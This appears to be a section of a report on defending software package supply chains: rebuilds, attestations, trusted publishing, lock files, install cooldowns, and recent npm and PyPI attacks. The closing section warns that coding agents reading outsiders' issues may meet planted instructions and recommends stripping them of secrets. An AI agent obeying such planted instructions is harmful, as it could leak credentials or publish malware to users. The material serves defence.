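### Rebuilding a package from source

An outsider can check a release by building that version's source code on their own machine and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the published file. If the hashes match, the published file almost certainly came from that source. If they differ, someone has to investigate the cause.

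Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. Build tools may record the time or a folder name, or pack files in a different order. Maintainers have to remove these differences first, or comparing builds will raise false alarms.

Independent rebuilding detects tampering on the project's own build machines. In an analysis of a May 2026 attack on npm packages, SLSA (2026) points out that an independent rebuilder does not share those machines, so malware added there would appear as a mismatch between the rebuilt and published packages. Rebuilding cannot detect malicious source code. A rebuild from xz's release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, because the archive contained it.

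Large machine learning packages are hard to rebuild. PyTorch's wheels contain compiled code for several kinds of GPU, so an outsider would need the same versions of the compilers and NVIDIA's tools, and a lot of computing time. Nobody seems to have published a rebuild of PyTorch or vLLM that matched the official files. Transformers should be easier because it is written in Python and needs no compiling, but nobody seems to have published a matching rebuild of it either.

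Unpacking the published file and comparing its contents with the repository is simpler, and for packages like Transformers it catches much of the same tampering. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) recommends this check, which would have exposed the malicious code in LiteLLM but is little help with compiled code.

### What an attestation proves

An attestation records the hash of a package file and the repository, branch and CI job that produced the file. The build platform signs the attestation. A user who verifies the signature learns that this exact file came from that job.

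SLSA ranks builds by how hard it is to falsify the record:

- At level 1, the project publishes a record of how it built the package, which may be unsigned.
- At level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the record. npm's built-in attestations reach this level.
- At level 3, the platform also prevents builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach.

An attestation helps against dependency confusion because an impostor cannot produce one that names the real project's repository. A missing attestation can also expose an upload made with a stolen token, but only if users expect one and notice its absence. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack, so users probably would not have found a missing attestation suspicious at the time.

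A valid attestation shows where a package came from, not that its code is harmless. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 npm packages from TanStack, a maker of tools for web applications. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA, the attackers had opened a pull request, and a badly configured CI job ran the code in it with the project's permissions. That code altered a cache of files that CI jobs reuse to save time. When TanStack's release job loaded the altered files, the attackers' code took over the job's identity and published the malware.

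The resulting attestations were genuine and named the correct repository, job and branch. Several reports described them as level 3, but according to SLSA the build platform did not isolate its caches as that level requires. That isolation would have blocked this route. A simpler alarm for successful uploads from failed jobs could also have worked, because both jobs that published malware ended in failure.

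Three weeks later, attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 malicious npm packages from Red Hat. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attackers added a false release job to temporary branches without changing the protected main branch. The attestations were valid again. Because an attestation records the branch, a user who accepted only packages built from the main branch would probably have rejected these. The same rule would have accepted TanStack's packages. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

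SLSA now has a separate set of levels for source code, with records of whether a change had the required review and who was involved. A company could require both source and build records before installing a package, which would make the Red Hat attack harder to repeat because the attacker would also need a reviewer's approval. Few organisations can check every record for thousands of dependencies, so under SLSA's proposal a trusted verifier would check them once and publish a signed summary.

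There is little public information on whether PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM publish attestations consistently. PyPI displays any attestation on a file's page, so a user can check a particular release, but this would not cover the GPU builds that PyTorch distributes from its own index. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 does not list attestation checking among the new features, so Python users probably still need a separate tool for it.

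### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing works in three steps:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which CI job may publish the package.
2. When that job runs, the CI provider gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. The registry compares the statement with the maintainer's settings and issues a credential that expires within minutes.

Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived token to steal, and Mozilla.ai writes that it therefore eliminates the kind of attack that hit LiteLLM. But the TanStack and Red Hat attackers published through trusted publishing, so an attacker who controls the CI job, or an account that can change it, may not need to steal a token.

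Projects can also have a person approve each release. PyPI's April 2026 guidance recommends setting up GitHub so that the publishing job waits for a review. On npm, a CI job can now submit a version that stays unpublished until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a hardware key. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can approve such a version only after npm has scanned it for malware. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with tokens that skip the second factor.

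These approvals would not stop an attacker in Jia Tan's position, who could approve their own release.

Some maintainers may be better off not publishing from CI. The OpenJS Foundation's *publishing securely on npm* recommends that small, trusted teams with security-critical packages publish from their own machines, using a strong second authentication factor. This avoids complicated CI settings like those behind the TanStack attack, but it exposes the release to any malware on the maintainer's machine. The right choice probably depends on whether a team is better at securing its CI or its laptops.

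Adoption of trusted publishing is hard to measure. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* covered only 27 of the most downloaded npm packages, too few to represent the registry. Commit inferred trusted publishing from attestations, which packages could already have without it, so the true share may be lower than half. Comparable 2026 figures for PyPI are lacking, though pip uses trusted publishing.

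### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

Trusted publishing also depends on the registry identifying the right repository. The security company Bloom Security found that npm identified some repositories only by name. GitHub, which owns npm, lets people reuse a name after its owner has renamed, moved or deleted the repository. If a maintainer registered a repository as a publisher but moved the code before releasing anything from it, a stranger could have created a new repository with the same name and published new versions of the maintainer's package.

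GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the signed statement, but npm ignored the number until the first successful release. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Bloom researcher Golan Myers, who compared this to a lock that checks the address on the door instead of who owns the house. Packages released this way also received valid attestations. The attacker's repository had the old name, so a user who checked only that could have missed the change of owner.

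Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the packages had over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average. Most were therefore probably minor, but malware in one of them could steal the credentials for a more popular one. Bloom tested the attack only on its own packages, and Myers said it was unknown whether anyone else had used it.

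Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, 118 days after the report.

A new trusted publishing setup on npm now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes from it. The first successful release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. This fixes the flaw for setups that maintainers abandoned without using, although npm still appears to rely on the repository's name during those 48 hours. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older setups that had already published to their repositories' permanent identities. According to Bloom, those setups were not exposed.

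### Lock files

A lock file protects a user from files that change after the team has chosen them. The installer hashes every file it downloads and stops if a hash is not listed in the lock file.

The hashes matter as much as the version numbers. A release on PyPI can contain several files for different types of computer, and until July 2026 a project could add new files to a release of any age. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added malware to an old, widely trusted version. A list of version numbers alone, such as the output of `pip freeze`, would not have protected anyone from this. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that PyPI knows of no such attack but introduced the 14-day limit to prevent one.

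Both major Python installers, uv and pip, improved their support for hashes in 2026. `uv lock` creates a lock file with hashes. Pip has a similar command, `pip lock`, and since version 26.1 it can install from the resulting file, though its developers still call this experimental. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *This Week in Package Management* that uv 0.13 enforces the hash requirement in some settings files where earlier versions ignored it, so installations that used to succeed may now fail.

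A lock file created or updated during an attack still locks in the malicious version, and few people will read the whole file. When Willison locked two packages with pip, the lock file was 519 lines long.

CI jobs need fixed versions too. In March 2026, a job OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript package for web requests. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland reports that OpenAI traced this to the use of a movable version label instead of a fixed hash, and to the lack of a waiting period. OpenAI replaced the certificates that identify its desktop applications, including ChatGPT and Codex.

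### Waiting before installing a release

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore files uploaded too recently. In its April guidance, PyPI uses three days as an example. A user can add one line to the settings of either installer:

- for pip, `uploaded-prior-to = P3D`
- for uv, `exclude-newer = "P3D"`

PyPI recommends putting the line in the machine-wide settings so that it applies to every project. This is especially useful with coding agents, which may install packages without asking. Bloom, which sells protection against such risks, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's. Even a much lower number would be too many to check by hand.

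A waiting period for new releases has to use upload times recorded by the registry. Composer, which installs PHP packages, delayed introducing its waiting period because publishers controlled the dates in its existing records, so an attacker could have made a new release look old (Shocm, 2026, *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy*).

The developer gsprochette found that a general waiting period in uv blocked PyTorch's GPU builds because the files on PyTorch's own index had no upload dates. Applying the wait only to PyPI made the builds installable again, but it left one of the project's most important dependencies without a wait.

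Even a short wait before installing new releases would have outlasted most known attacks. The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx lasted only hours. The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks, and in eight of them the malicious package was available for less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). His sample consisted of prominent attacks, so it leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

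The length of the wait matters in the remaining cases. The fake torchtriton package was available for about five days, so a seven-day wait would have protected someone who installed it on 29 December, but a three-day wait would not. The first xz release with the backdoor was public for almost five weeks, so neither wait would have been long enough.

### The cost to security fixes

A new release may fix a flaw that attackers are already using. A team that waits seven days before installing every release stays exposed to such flaws for up to seven days longer. This risk will probably grow as AI finds more flaws.

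The usual solution is to exempt security fixes. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, began waiting three days by default in July 2026. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says security updates still open immediately. Users of pip and uv can set the wait to zero for a single installation, and PyPI advises them to run a vulnerability scanner to know when to do this.

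The exemption only covers announced flaws, so if a maintainer fixes a security hole without publishing a warning, Dependabot will delay the release like any other. A team also needs to read the updates it exempts, because an urgent update can be malicious too. Even so, a short wait with exemptions is a good default for most teams, since it has little downside and would have stopped most of the ten attacks Woodruff examined.

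An outdated installer can ignore the waiting-period setting without warning, as happened in an attack on the JavaScript tool Nx mentioned in *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026). Newer versions of npm and pnpm, another JavaScript installer, stop with an error when they find a setting they do not recognise.

### If everyone waited

A waiting period works only if someone discovers the malware in the meantime. Willison, who recommends waiting, says it relies on the hope that somebody else will spot the attack. If only victims discovered malware, having everyone wait would just delay the discovery.

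The LiteLLM case gives some support to this worry. Mozilla.ai repeats AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that people discovered the malware because a bug in it crashed a machine. If nobody had installed the package for three days, that crash would have happened three days later.

However, many people check packages for malware without installing them for real use. Researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI and report the malware they find. npm now scans packages on publication. Larson writes in *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* that people detect and remove the vast majority of malware within hours of upload.

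Those fast detections happened while most people were still installing releases immediately, and there seem to be no figures for how many came from scanners and how many from victims. If everyone waited before installing, the delay would probably still stop malware that scanners recognise. It would do less against malware that people notice only through its side effects, as Freund did with xz. Registries could partly make up for this by installing new releases on isolated machines as soon as they are published and watching what they do. Some people will also always install early, to test a release or to get a security fix.

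### Secrets that agents and CI jobs should not hold

An agent that reads outsiders' issues or pull requests should not hold publishing tokens, signing keys, cloud credentials, a maintainer's SSH keys or permission to change the repository, because the text it reads may contain an attacker's instructions. To review a change, it needs only to read the code and post a comment. If it has to run the contributor's code, it should use an isolated machine that shares no cache with the release job, as the TanStack attack showed. The same limits apply to ordinary CI jobs, and many machine learning projects do not meet them. For *Inside the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Mitiga scanned 10,000 public machine learning repositories and found unnecessary permissions in 42.7% and jobs that ran outsiders' code with elevated permissions in 27.2%. Mitiga is a security company, and it did not test whether an attacker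 could exploit each case. Still, it soundly recommends giving every job read-only access by default and moving the few that need to change or publish something into a separate process that a person has to approve.
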